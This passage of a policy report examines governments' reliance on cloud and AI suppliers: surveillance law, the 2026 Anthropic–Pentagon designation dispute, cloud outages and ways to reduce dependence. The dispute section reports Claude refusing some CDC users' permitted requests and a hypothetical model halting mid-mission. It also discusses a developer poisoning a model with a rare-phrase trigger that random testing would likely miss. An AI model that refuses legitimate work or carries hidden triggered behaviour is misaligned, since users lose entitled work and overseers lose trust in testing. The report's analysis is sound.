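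Under the Act, investigators generally need a warrant to read content on those machines, and a judge can issue one only if there is probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. The provider can ask the court to cancel or narrow the demand if the customer is foreign and disclosure would break the law of a country that has a special agreement with the United States, as Britain and Australia do. For other countries, the court can weigh the conflict of laws under older principles. The Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data if only the customer holds the key.

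Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act served a different purpose and had a looser test. It let intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence drew up procedures for choosing targets and handling their data, and a special court could approve the programme for up to a year. The government then sent directives to communications and cloud providers. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The agencies did not have to suspect a target of a crime. They only had to be seeking foreign intelligence, which includes information about the conduct of foreign affairs and so covers a foreign ministry's negotiating papers much more clearly than benefit claims.

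In April 2024 Congress widened the range of companies that must help. The law already covered anyone who offered computer storage or processing to the public, which included the hyperscalers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), it now also covered other service providers with access to equipment that transmits or stores communications. Hotels, homes, community facilities and restaurants were exempt. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, warned that the wording could reach landlords and maintenance workers. It also cited a New York Times report that the company in the court ruling that prompted the change was a data centre.

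The change matters most to a government that tries to avoid the hyperscalers by putting its own servers in somebody else's building. The landlord may have no account on those servers and may not know what runs on them, but it can physically access the equipment. It is less clear how far the change applies abroad, because the Congressional Research Service describes the programme as collecting from communications systems inside the United States.

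Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026, but collection under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire, that providers keep their protection from lawsuits, and that the court can still hold a provider in contempt for disobeying. The court reportedly approved the current programme in March 2026 for one year. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives 17 March 2027 as the last day of collection. As of 18 November, negotiators in Congress had not settled whether to renew the law through the annual defence bill.

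Much of the argument in Washington is about whether agents should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* points out that such a warrant would not protect users outside the United States. If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a court order for each target, which requires probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would protect a private citizen in Lyon far better than it would protect the French state, because the law counts a foreign government and its departments as foreign powers.

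Under either law, a provider can hand over only what it can obtain, so if a ministry holds its own encryption keys, its stored claims stay unreadable even if the provider is ordered to hand them over. Requests to a managed model service are more exposed. For example, as long as AWS retains requests to Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock, a government can demand the copy. Turning retention off removes the stored copy, but AWS might still be able to comply with an order to collect requests as they arrive.

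### Whether a provider could refuse

In June 2025 a committee of the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without France's consent. Carniaux said he could not, but added that this had never happened and that Microsoft challenges requests it considers unfounded. AWS reports that, since it began publishing the figure in 2020, it has not disclosed to the American government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. Outsiders can't easily check such statements, because American law lets companies publish the number of national-security orders only in broad ranges.

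A company can fight an order in court, but it can't refuse to comply indefinitely. Yahoo refused to comply with directives under the short-lived law that preceded section 702. In 2008 the surveillance court ordered it to obey, even though that law had expired, and the government sought fines starting at $250,000 a day. Yahoo complied and then lost its appeal. That precedent is one reason to doubt that providers could ignore section 702 directives now that Congress has let the section lapse.

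Microsoft has gone further than its rivals in promising to resist a cut-off. In April 2025 it told European governments that it would contest in court any order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and it offered to write this into their contracts. The promise is useful because a court might delay or overturn an order that the company would otherwise have obeyed immediately. Microsoft and its rivals also sell "sovereign" clouds, which are meant to limit foreign control.

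Microsoft's promise to fight the suspension of cloud operations in Europe would help less against ordinary sanctions. Sanctions make it a crime to keep serving a listed person, so no official has to order Microsoft to disconnect a named account. The company has to decide for itself how much to switch off, and its staff face prosecution if they get it wrong. It can ask the Treasury for a licence or sue over what the rules mean, but in the meantime it is safer to disconnect the customer. The promise also may not cover the loss of a single official's account, which is what happened in The Hague.

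## Court evidence on who can change or stop a model in a classified cloud

In 2026 two American courts had to consider what a supplier can technically do to a government's system, which press reports seldom establish. The question arose because the Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about how much control the company had over its Claude models on military networks. The Trump administration and the court papers call the department the Department of War.

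Most of the technical evidence comes from the two sides in the case. Anthropic had reason to play down its control over Claude, and the department had reason to exaggerate it. A statement deserves more weight if the witness made it under oath, or if the other side could have contradicted it and didn't.

### The two prohibitions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

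In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said the department would otherwise designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation, which excludes the company from the department's contracts and subcontracts. Within days, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by early September.

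Anthropic had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret clearance, and Claude held a FedRAMP High authorisation. The department had recorded no supply-chain concern about the company before March.

The dispute involved three kinds of control over a model, and the evidence differs for each.

| Control over | What it allows | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy | Reading requests; altering or stopping the model in use | Whoever operated the machines, but not Anthropic |
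| The next version | Training its behaviour; deciding whether to install it | Anthropic trained it; the department approved it |
| The contract | Setting the permitted uses; ending supply | Both sides, since either could refuse the other's terms |

### The running copy

The department justified the designation with a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company might try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. In a court statement of 17 March, he again warned that Anthropic could shut off access.

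Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, testified that this was impossible. Anthropic delivers a model to the department or one of its main contractors and has no access to it afterwards, so it can't read the department's prompts, alter the model or shut it off remotely. Claude Gov, the version made for national security agencies, includes a program that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic never receives the scores and the program can't block anything. Anthropic therefore can't enforce the two prohibitions by technical means or see directly whether the department obeys them.

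The government did not rebut this. Michael's next statement, a week later, left out the claim about shutting Claude off, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The department had access to the software and was auditing it for tampering, but it never told the California court that it had found any. Anthropic's account served its own case, but on this point it is about as reliable as a litigant's evidence can be without an independent inspection.

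Other people, such as the AWS employees who run the air-gapped clouds of American intelligence agencies, could stop the running copy. The California order mentions cloud providers mainly as testers of new models, because the case was about Anthropic's conduct. The litigation therefore did not establish who at a provider could stop Claude, or on whose orders.

Anthropic has far more control over the copies that serve ordinary customers. *'Way out of line'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the company withdrew two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users in June 2026 because of a government order. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the government's action to a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. If our benefits ministry had built its summariser on one of those models through a managed model service, it would have lost the model even though it had broken no rule. A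 copy already installed on a classified network would presumably have kept running.

### The next version

To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department installs in place of the old one. It can't send a small patch, as other companies do for their software. Before approving a new model, the department and outside cloud providers test its security and give it prompts that resemble its intended work. They compare its answers with an established baseline and with people's answers. Anthropic responds to the department's feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

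After the government dropped the off-switch claim, it argued that Anthropic could "poison" a future version by hiding unwanted behaviour in it before delivery. Nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches its answers, so the department might not notice it. According to *US says model opacity, trust breakdown behind Anthropic risk designation* (Whitford, 2026), the government cited this opacity in its appeal brief, along with the speed of AI development and the breakdown of trust between the two sides.

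The appeals judges took up the argument at a hearing on 19 May. Judge Gregory Katsas said that, even without a real-time "kill switch", the department would worry that the model was unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

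This argument is weak because it applies to every developer. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that the department's tests would miss a planted fault. That gap in the government's case does not prove that the tests work. Suppose a new version wrongly refused one request in 10,000. A test with 3,000 random prompts would miss the fault about 74% of the time, and the department would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If somebody had deliberately tied the bad behaviour to a rare phrase, random prompts would be even less likely to reveal it.

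A model can also refuse a task without anyone interfering with it. Anthropic blocks some tasks, such as making biological weapons, and trains Claude to follow a written "constitution" of principles. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix the problem.

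Michael described a military version of this to the news site Defense One. In *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools*, he imagines a model that works out what its operators are doing during a mission and "stops working". This could happen without an off switch, because the developer's training decisions still affect how a running copy behaves. Anthropic trains Claude Gov to refuse less, particularly when it handles classified material, and the department can test for refusals before a mission but can't rule them out.

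Anthropic's public statements helped the government here. The D.C. Circuit quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has written that training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". In court, the company stressed that it could do little to Claude after delivery. These claims can both be true, because Amodei was describing training, not control over a running copy. But because Anthropic advertises how thoroughly it shapes its models, it can't easily persuade a judge that it has no influence over what they do for a customer.

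### The contract

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its suppliers and lists what it could have done under ordinary purchasing rules. The department could have ended a contract simply because that was in the government's interest, negotiated with a main contractor to remove a subcontractor, or declined to give Anthropic further work. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

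The government's better argument is that a supplier can cause trouble by interpreting its own terms. Michael stated that Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small news site, press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

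The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use. An officer planning a raid still needs to know in advance which uses the supplier accepts. At the May hearing, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines", Axios reported.

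The government's conduct also casts doubt on its claims. It threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and it let the military keep using Claude for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. A department that expected sabotage is unlikely to have done these things. Its conduct makes more sense if it wanted Claude badly and objected mainly to the terms.

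The designation was also narrower in practice than Hegseth's first announcement, which barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers told the California court that a contractor could still use Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. Code written by Claude could therefore enter a military system even after the department had removed Claude from it.

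### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws to designate Anthropic, which had to challenge each designation in a different court. The 2010 law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for example to deny its use.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California held that the older law was aimed at covert acts and did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no proper chance to respond. The ruling set aside that designation but did not require the department to buy anything from Anthropic. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported the next day that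 the government was expected to appeal.

Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the decision gives too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, and supported the government in the appeals case.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under the 2018 law by two votes to one. Katsas wrote for the majority that this law requires no bad motive and "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", in the passage quoted by Bot Mutiny. The majority relied not on an off switch but on the fact that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It reasoned that the department can't use an AI system that stays "trapped in amber". An old copy might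 be safe from its developer, but it would soon be out of date.

The majority also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation. It let Hegseth break completely with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the older law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it requires deliberate deception, which excludes a contractor that honestly enforces its stated restrictions. She also warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

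The two courts differ much more about the law than about the technology. Neither relied on Anthropic's ability to reach the running copy, and both recognised that a supplier could change a later version. In the majority's view, that influence can be a security risk even when the supplier is open about it. Taken literally, this reasoning could apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse certain tasks, which includes every large developer. The secretary would then decide which of them to exclude.

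On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, and the designation stands in the meantime. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, which is a small number to predict from.

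### One model on one cloud

The department's choice of cloud had helped make it dependent on Claude. Anthropic was the first frontier developer on the government's classified networks, where it had supplied models since June 2024, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*. Defense One reported that in late February 2026 the department had two large generative models on those networks, and that Claude was the only one at the frontier. A defence official told the site that one key reason was that Claude was the easiest to install on networks powered by AWS.

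AWS provides the largest part of JWCC, the Pentagon's joint cloud contract. It is also Anthropic's leading cloud provider, and Anthropic trains its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Among the other developers, Google runs its Gemini models on its own cloud and chips, xAI works with Oracle, and OpenAI relies mainly on Microsoft Azure. The Pentagon had contracts with four cloud companies and agreements with four frontier developers, but only one frontier model was available on its classified networks.

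Anthropic had to disclose in its brief that AWS and Google each own at least 10% of the company. If AWS is among the cloud providers that test new versions of Claude for the department, it is checking the work of a company it partly owns.

People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that replacing Claude on the classified networks would take at least three months, and perhaps 12 or more. Staff would have to change how they fed data into the models, rework how they shared data with intelligence agencies that also used Claude, and check that the new models performed as the military expected. The 180-day deadline fell between the two estimates, so the department could have met it comfortably or been left without a comparable tool for six months.

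Civilian agencies removed Claude much faster. The government's personnel office blocked access immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week, according to the California court. Department of Homeland Security staff were told to block the company's tools at the firewall. The agencies needed no help from Anthropic or a cloud provider, which shows that a government customer can easily cut off its own workload, although finding a replacement takes longer.

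Anthropic's rivals OpenAI, Google and xAI had already accepted the department's terms for unclassified work, according to Built In, a technology news site. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. A defence official expected more frontier models to be widely available on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, before the summer. But a rival model can replace Claude inside a classified system only after staff finish the integration and testing that Defense One's sources described.

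AWS did not answer Defense One's request for comment in February. Amazon, Google and Microsoft filed no briefs in their own names in the appeals case. Industry groups including TechNet (2026) filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of Google and OpenAI in a personal capacity. In California, trade associations described contractors ending contracts and struggling to decide what to do with products that already contained work done with Claude. A cloud company that sells to the Pentagon faces the same problem on a larger scale, because it must keep Claude away from its military customers while offering it to everyone else.

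## Outage records, cost estimates and ways to reduce dependence

When the Pentagon decided to stop using Claude, it gave its staff six months to prepare. Accidents interrupt government computing far more often than decisions do, and they come without warning. After the worst accidents, cloud providers publish reports on how their systems failed. Customers can rarely check these reports, but they are still the best public evidence of how accidents stop government workloads.

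### October 2025

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Northern Virginia lost contact with DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services also use. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to the software that maintains the database's addresses in the DNS. One program plans which machines should receive traffic, and several copies of a second program carry out the plans. One of these copies ran unusually slowly and overwrote a new plan with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old plan as out of date, which left the database without an address. The software could not repair this, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

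They restored the address in under three hours, but the incident lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's physical servers also relied on DynamoDB. When the database came back, that system tried to re-register so many servers at once that it jammed, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Virtual machines that were already running stayed up, but for much of the day customers could not reliably start new ones. If our benefits ministry had run its claims summariser on rented servers in Virginia, the summariser would probably have kept working, but the ministry could not have added machines to handle a busy Monday.

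Some customers outside Virginia could not log in to AWS's management console for about an hour and a half because their logins depended on systems there. Customers could not open support cases either. An official who wanted to move a workload to another region might therefore have been unable to start the move or ask AWS for help.

On 29 October, Microsoft's Azure Front Door, the network that receives visitors' traffic and passes it to applications, failed after what Microsoft called "an inadvertent tenant configuration change", in a statement quoted by The Stack. The failure disrupted at least 20 Azure services, including the portal customers use to manage their machines. It lasted eight hours and 20 minutes, according to the times in *Azure AFD Outage* (2025), an account by the insurer Parametrix. Mintlify's *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage* (2025) lists the Scottish Parliament among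 the organisations affected. During such a failure, an AI model behind Front Door can be running normally but unreachable.

### The outages of 2026

| Start | Provider and place | Duration | Cause | AI services affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | AWS, United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Prolonged | Drone strikes | None reported |
| 15 July | Google, Netherlands | 14 h 55 min | Brief voltage drop, then a cooling failure | None reported |
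| 29 September | Microsoft, Sweden | 5 h 55 min | Overloaded settings service | Azure OpenAI and other model services |
| 30 September | Microsoft, 33 regions | 5 h 45 min | Surge of network updates | None reported |
| 20 October | Google, London | 6 h 8 min | Power cut; generators did not start | A tool for building models |
| 12 November | Microsoft 365, worldwide | 23 h 50 min | Hidden software bug | Copilot; some Claude services |

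The March outage was the only one on this list caused deliberately. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that drones directly struck two AWS data centres in the Emirates during the war with Iran, and that another strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain. AWS divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites that can take over from one another. w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* quotes AWS's notice that two of the three zones in the Emirates were significantly impaired. Some services in the third also had trouble because they relied on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that this design protects against a local fire or power cut but not against strikes on several sites at once.

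Later that month, drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again, and Amazon helped customers move their work elsewhere, according to Capacity's *AWS Bahrain outage linked to drone activity* (2026). A ministry required to keep its claims inside the country could not have accepted that help.

The July outage began with a three-millisecond voltage drop. Google Cloud (2026) reports that it led to nearly 15 hours of interruptions to three specialised services.

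The Swedish outage was a failure of AI services in particular. Before Azure OpenAI answers a request, it looks up the customer's settings. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes how a routine software deployment erased the stored copies of these settings at the busiest time of day. Lookups rose to about 20 times their normal level, and the machines processing them ran out of network connections. Automatic health checks then marked these machines as faulty and restarted them, which left even fewer to handle the lookups. Engineers needed more than five hours to find and fix this loop.

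Azure customers can have the service process their requests in one region only, within a larger area such as the EU, or anywhere in the world. A ministry that chose only Sweden would have had the most control over where its claims were processed but the least protection from this failure. The following evening, a surge of updates disrupted networking in 33 regions. Microsoft told customers there was "nothing that customers could have done to avoid or minimize impact".

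Google's London outage shows how a fault can get past several layers of protection. The data centre had two power feeds, but one was disconnected for repairs when an underground cable fault cut the other. According to Google Cloud (2026), the controller that should have started the generators was measuring voltage on the wrong side of an open switch. It detected a healthy supply that was not reaching the building, and the batteries ran out within minutes.

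Only one of the region's three zones lost power, but customers' systems all switched to the other two at once and used up the spare capacity there. Parts of the control plane also depended on the zone that had lost power. As a result, some customers' paid backups did not start. According to *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), the outage affected courts and hospitals as well as banks.

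### A day without Microsoft 365

The November outage disrupted more public bodies than any of these. It lasted from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report by the consultancy 365Fanatic. *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (ABC News, 2026) reported that Britain's Supreme Court and city employees in Austin, Texas, received no email. The National Health Service had to work around the outage. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that several courts delayed cases. Australia's federal police and spy agency also had trouble, according to *Microsoft outage comes after Pentagon signed $9.7b software deal* (Cook, 2026).

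The bug behind Microsoft's November outage of Microsoft 365 arrived in a July update and lay dormant for over three months. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Microsoft had tested the update on weaker machines, where the bug did less harm. In November, traffic from Teams moved onto the gateway servers that also handle email, while nearly 14% of their capacity was out of service. Servers began to freeze, and their traffic moved to other servers, which then froze too. Within two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding. Engineers could not fix the problem by undoing the latest change, because the faulty update was months old.

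The outage also affected Microsoft's assistant Copilot (Microsoft, 2026). Some Copilot features depend on users' mailboxes, so the outage could disable those features even where the AI model was working. Deutscher notes that organisations running Microsoft's email software on their own servers were unaffected.

Microsoft's explanation changed over eight days. It first blamed a network capacity upgrade, then blamed the July update combined with an unrelated loss of capacity. Its final report attributed the lost capacity to planned maintenance. These explanations may be compatible, but no customer had the records needed to check them.

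A provider can also cut off a customer by mistake. Railway, a company that hosts other developers' software, blamed a 2026 outage on Google "incorrectly placing our account in a suspended status" (Hale, 2026, *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning*). If Railway's claim is correct, Google cut off a harmless customer through account suspension, a measure that policy researchers want to use against dangerous customers.

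### Ten agencies on one cloud

Each of these providers works nearly all the time. If ten agencies use services that are available 99.9% of the time, each agency loses service for about 8.8 of the year's 8,760 hours, whether or not they share a provider.

If all ten share one provider whose outages take them all down together, the chance that all ten are down at a given moment is 1 in 1,000. If each has its own provider and the providers fail independently, the chance is (1/1,000)^10, or 1 in 10^30.

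Separate providers do not reduce total downtime. With separate providers, at least one of the ten agencies would be down about 1% of the time, or 87 hours a year, compared with 8.8 hours on a shared provider. But while one agency is down, the others can usually help. If the benefits office's website fails, citizens can phone the office, unless the phone system, the email and the emergency payments office have all failed too.

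Real providers are not independent. They buy similar equipment and run some of the same software. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, regardless of who hosted them. Data centres in one city may share a power grid, and a war can damage several companies' buildings. One company's service may also rely on another's, as some Claude services relied on Microsoft's in November. American providers must all obey the same sanctions.

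Engineers can allow for this by assuming that a fraction of all failures has a common cause. If only 1% of each provider's downtime came from causes that hit all ten at once, the chance of finding all ten down would be 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, which is about five minutes a year. That chance is a hundred times lower than with one shared provider, but 10^25 times higher than the calculation that assumed independence gave. Nobody has published a good estimate of this fraction for the largest cloud providers, so any precise claim about the safety of using several clouds depends on a guess.

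### The Cambridge estimate

The most ambitious estimate of governments' exposure is in *The State as Tenant* (Commuri, 2026), an essay by a master's student for a risk prize at Cambridge. Commuri argues that states now lease part of their capacity to govern, rather than just buying computing. The essay estimates this exposure both in dollars and as an index.

Commuri's dollar estimate starts from the insurer Parametrix's figure of $500–650 million in losses from AWS's October 2025 outage. Over 15 hours, this comes to $33–43 million an hour, although Commuri gives $37–43 million. Indirect effects raise the rate to perhaps $55 million an hour. Commuri then estimates that major outages put $55 billion of American GDP "at risk" in 2025 and $115–140 billion in 2030.

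The steps in Commuri's estimate are not very consistent. Commuri cites more than 150 hours of significant outages a year, and 150 hours at $55 million an hour comes to about $8 billion, roughly a seventh of the $55 billion. Commuri says the $55 billion is a proxy for activity that depends on the cloud, not a forecast of losses, so it does not measure the yearly cost of outages. Commuri also predicts that the risk will double every three years, but the essay's figures imply doubling about every four or five years. The essay's evidence that concentration makes outages worse is that both rose between 2020 and 2025, but general cloud use also rose over that period.

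Commuri says the AWS outage took the British tax authority's online portal down for 15 hours. That is roughly the length of the whole AWS incident, which Commuri misdates to 25 October. AWS fixed the original database fault in under three hours, so the portal may have been down for much less time.

The index is more useful for comparing policies. It multiplies three numbers between 0 and 1:

**exposure = D × C × L**

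D is the share of a state's essential functions that run on commercial clouds. C is the largest provider's share of the government's cloud use. L is lock-in, which is 0 if the state has shown that it can replace its provider and 1 if it cannot. A score above 0.25 makes a state "structurally vulnerable", and one above 0.50 makes it critically dependent. India scores 0.06, Britain 0.27 and Denmark 0.38. Denmark's score is high because its government is highly digital and has few alternatives to American clouds.

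Commuri calls the inputs indicative, and small changes to them move Britain into a lower category.

| British inputs | Score | Commuri's category |
|---|---|---|
| Original: D 0.65, C 0.55, L 0.75 | 0.27 | Vulnerable |
| Each input 10% lower | 0.20 | Manageable |
| Largest provider's share 40% instead of 55% | 0.20 | Manageable |
| Three American providers with a third each | 0.16 | Manageable |

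Nobody has measured C for the British government. The British competition investigation estimated that AWS and Microsoft each held up to 40% of the whole national market, so it is possible, but unproven, that one provider has 55% of government use. The last row of the table shows a flaw in the formula. If Britain divided its work equally among Amazon, Google and Microsoft, its score would fall by about 40%, even though one American sanctions order could still stop all three.

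The formula also treats political cut-offs and outages as the same danger. A state that could replace its provider within six months would have a low L and therefore a low score. That ability would help against a political cut-off that came with some warning, but it would not help a claimant whose payment was due during an outage.

### How contracts raise the cost of leaving

Lock-in often begins with a low price. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, announced through its OneGov programme that agencies could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's chatbots for $1 for a year. Google offered its Gemini models for 47 cents per agency. These prices saved agencies money and let them try several models. Six months after the Anthropic offer was announced, the president ordered every agency to stop using the company's products, which showed that a cheap contract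 gives little protection against losing access.

A trial becomes lock-in when an agency builds its work around the product. Suppose the benefits ministry gets its summariser for $1, but moving to a rival would cost $2 million in new connections, testing and training, plus the rival's fee of $500,000 a year. Switching would cost $4.5 million over five years, so the current supplier could charge up to $900,000 a year before switching would save the ministry money.

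In 2024, ProPublica reported an earlier case of this. After a series of cyberattacks, Microsoft had offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited time. Former employees said the company expected agencies to start paying when the offer ended, because replacing the new tools would be expensive and disruptive. The upgrades may also have made the agencies safer, which is partly why officials found them hard to refuse.

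In May 2026 the Pentagon signed a $9.7 billion deal for Microsoft products through the reseller Dell. According to Cook, the deal brought together software that the department, the intelligence agencies and the Coast Guard mostly already used. Cook also puts the cost at roughly $422 million a year for five years, or about $2.1 billion, so that figure and the $9.7 billion must measure different things. A single agreement gives the government more bargaining power over price, but leaving later would affect all these organisations at once, which makes a threat to leave less believable.

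### Several clouds and the right to move

The usual remedy is to run a workload on more than one cloud. Suppose the ministry kept a working copy of its summariser on each of two clouds, both available 99.9% of the time. If their outages were independent, both copies would be down at the same time for about 32 seconds a year. If 5% of each cloud's downtime had a cause common to both, that would rise to about 26 minutes, still far less than the 8.8 hours for a single cloud.

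These figures assume that the second copy takes over immediately. The ministry therefore needs up-to-date claims in both places, a login system that does not depend on either provider, and chips reserved in advance. The London outage showed the risk of many customers relying on the same spare capacity. The backup may also use a different AI model, whose summaries could leave out different things, so the ministry would have to test both models and tell caseworkers which one wrote each summary. If the ministry uses the same developer's model on both clouds, that developer could still withdraw the model from both. An open-weight model avoids this because the ministry can keep its own copies.

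Using two clouds also doubles some oversight work. The ministry has to read two sets of security reports, and staff at two companies might gain access to claims. A small council without time to supervise two clouds may be safer with one that is well run.

Portability rules are a cheaper way to reduce dependence. Under the EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, cloud providers must help customers switch. The notice period cannot exceed two months, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days. Switching fees end in January 2027. These rules would help an institution like the International Criminal Court, which had months to consider the risk of losing Microsoft's services, but they would not help customers during a 24-hour outage.

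Moving the files is easier than replacing a managed model service. A ministry that leaves one has to rewrite the instructions it gave the old model, replace the provider's safety filters and retest everything. It should also take its logs, because if the old provider deletes them after the contract ends, an auditor can no longer find out why last year's summaries left out medical evidence.

### Supervising the providers

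EU financial regulators named 19 technology companies, including Google Cloud, as critical suppliers to the bloc's banks and insurers in 2025. Britain put Google Cloud, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle under direct supervision for the same reason in July 2026, according to *Google Cloud outage in UK eases after impacting digital banks*, a Reuters story carried by KSL.

Under the EU's rules, supervisors can demand documents, inspect a provider's premises and recommend changes. Their access gives them information that no single bank has. For example, they can ask whether two supposedly separate services rely on the same login system, or whether a provider has tested its generators with one power feed disconnected. They can fine a provider that withholds information, but they cannot order it to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national regulators can make banks stop using the service.

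Supervision did not prevent Google's London outage, which came three months after Britain's decision. On the day of the outage, the Financial Conduct Authority said it was in contact with Google and the affected firms. A fairer test of supervision will be whether regulators learn more about the causes than customers do, and whether the same fault happens again.

These rules protect the financial system. A benefits ministry uses some of the same data centres, so it gains indirectly from any repairs, but it has no right to see what the supervisors find. Governments could extend the arrangement to public services. This would improve oversight more than the other remedies because it would give one authority access to several providers without moving any workloads. However, the government would still depend on the companies it supervised.

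### Public computing and sovereign clouds

A state can also own the machines, so that no provider can suspend its account. Organisations that ran their own email servers kept their email during the Microsoft 365 outage in November 2026. But state-owned systems can also fail. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre stopped more than 600 public systems and destroyed a file store that had no backup elsewhere. *Trump tells Americans "relax" after wave of tech chaos* (Backus, 2026) reports that a classified network at the US National Security Agency failed five days after the outage began. Officials said the incidents appeared unrelated.

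Publicly owned AI computing still depends on foreign suppliers for chips, software updates and usually models. It is also expensive to leave idle, and the benefits ministry needs only a few chips. Several departments could share one public cloud, though a fault there would stop them all, as it would on Azure. Commuri proposes a sensible middle course, in which states build their own capacity only for the functions whose loss would do the most harm.

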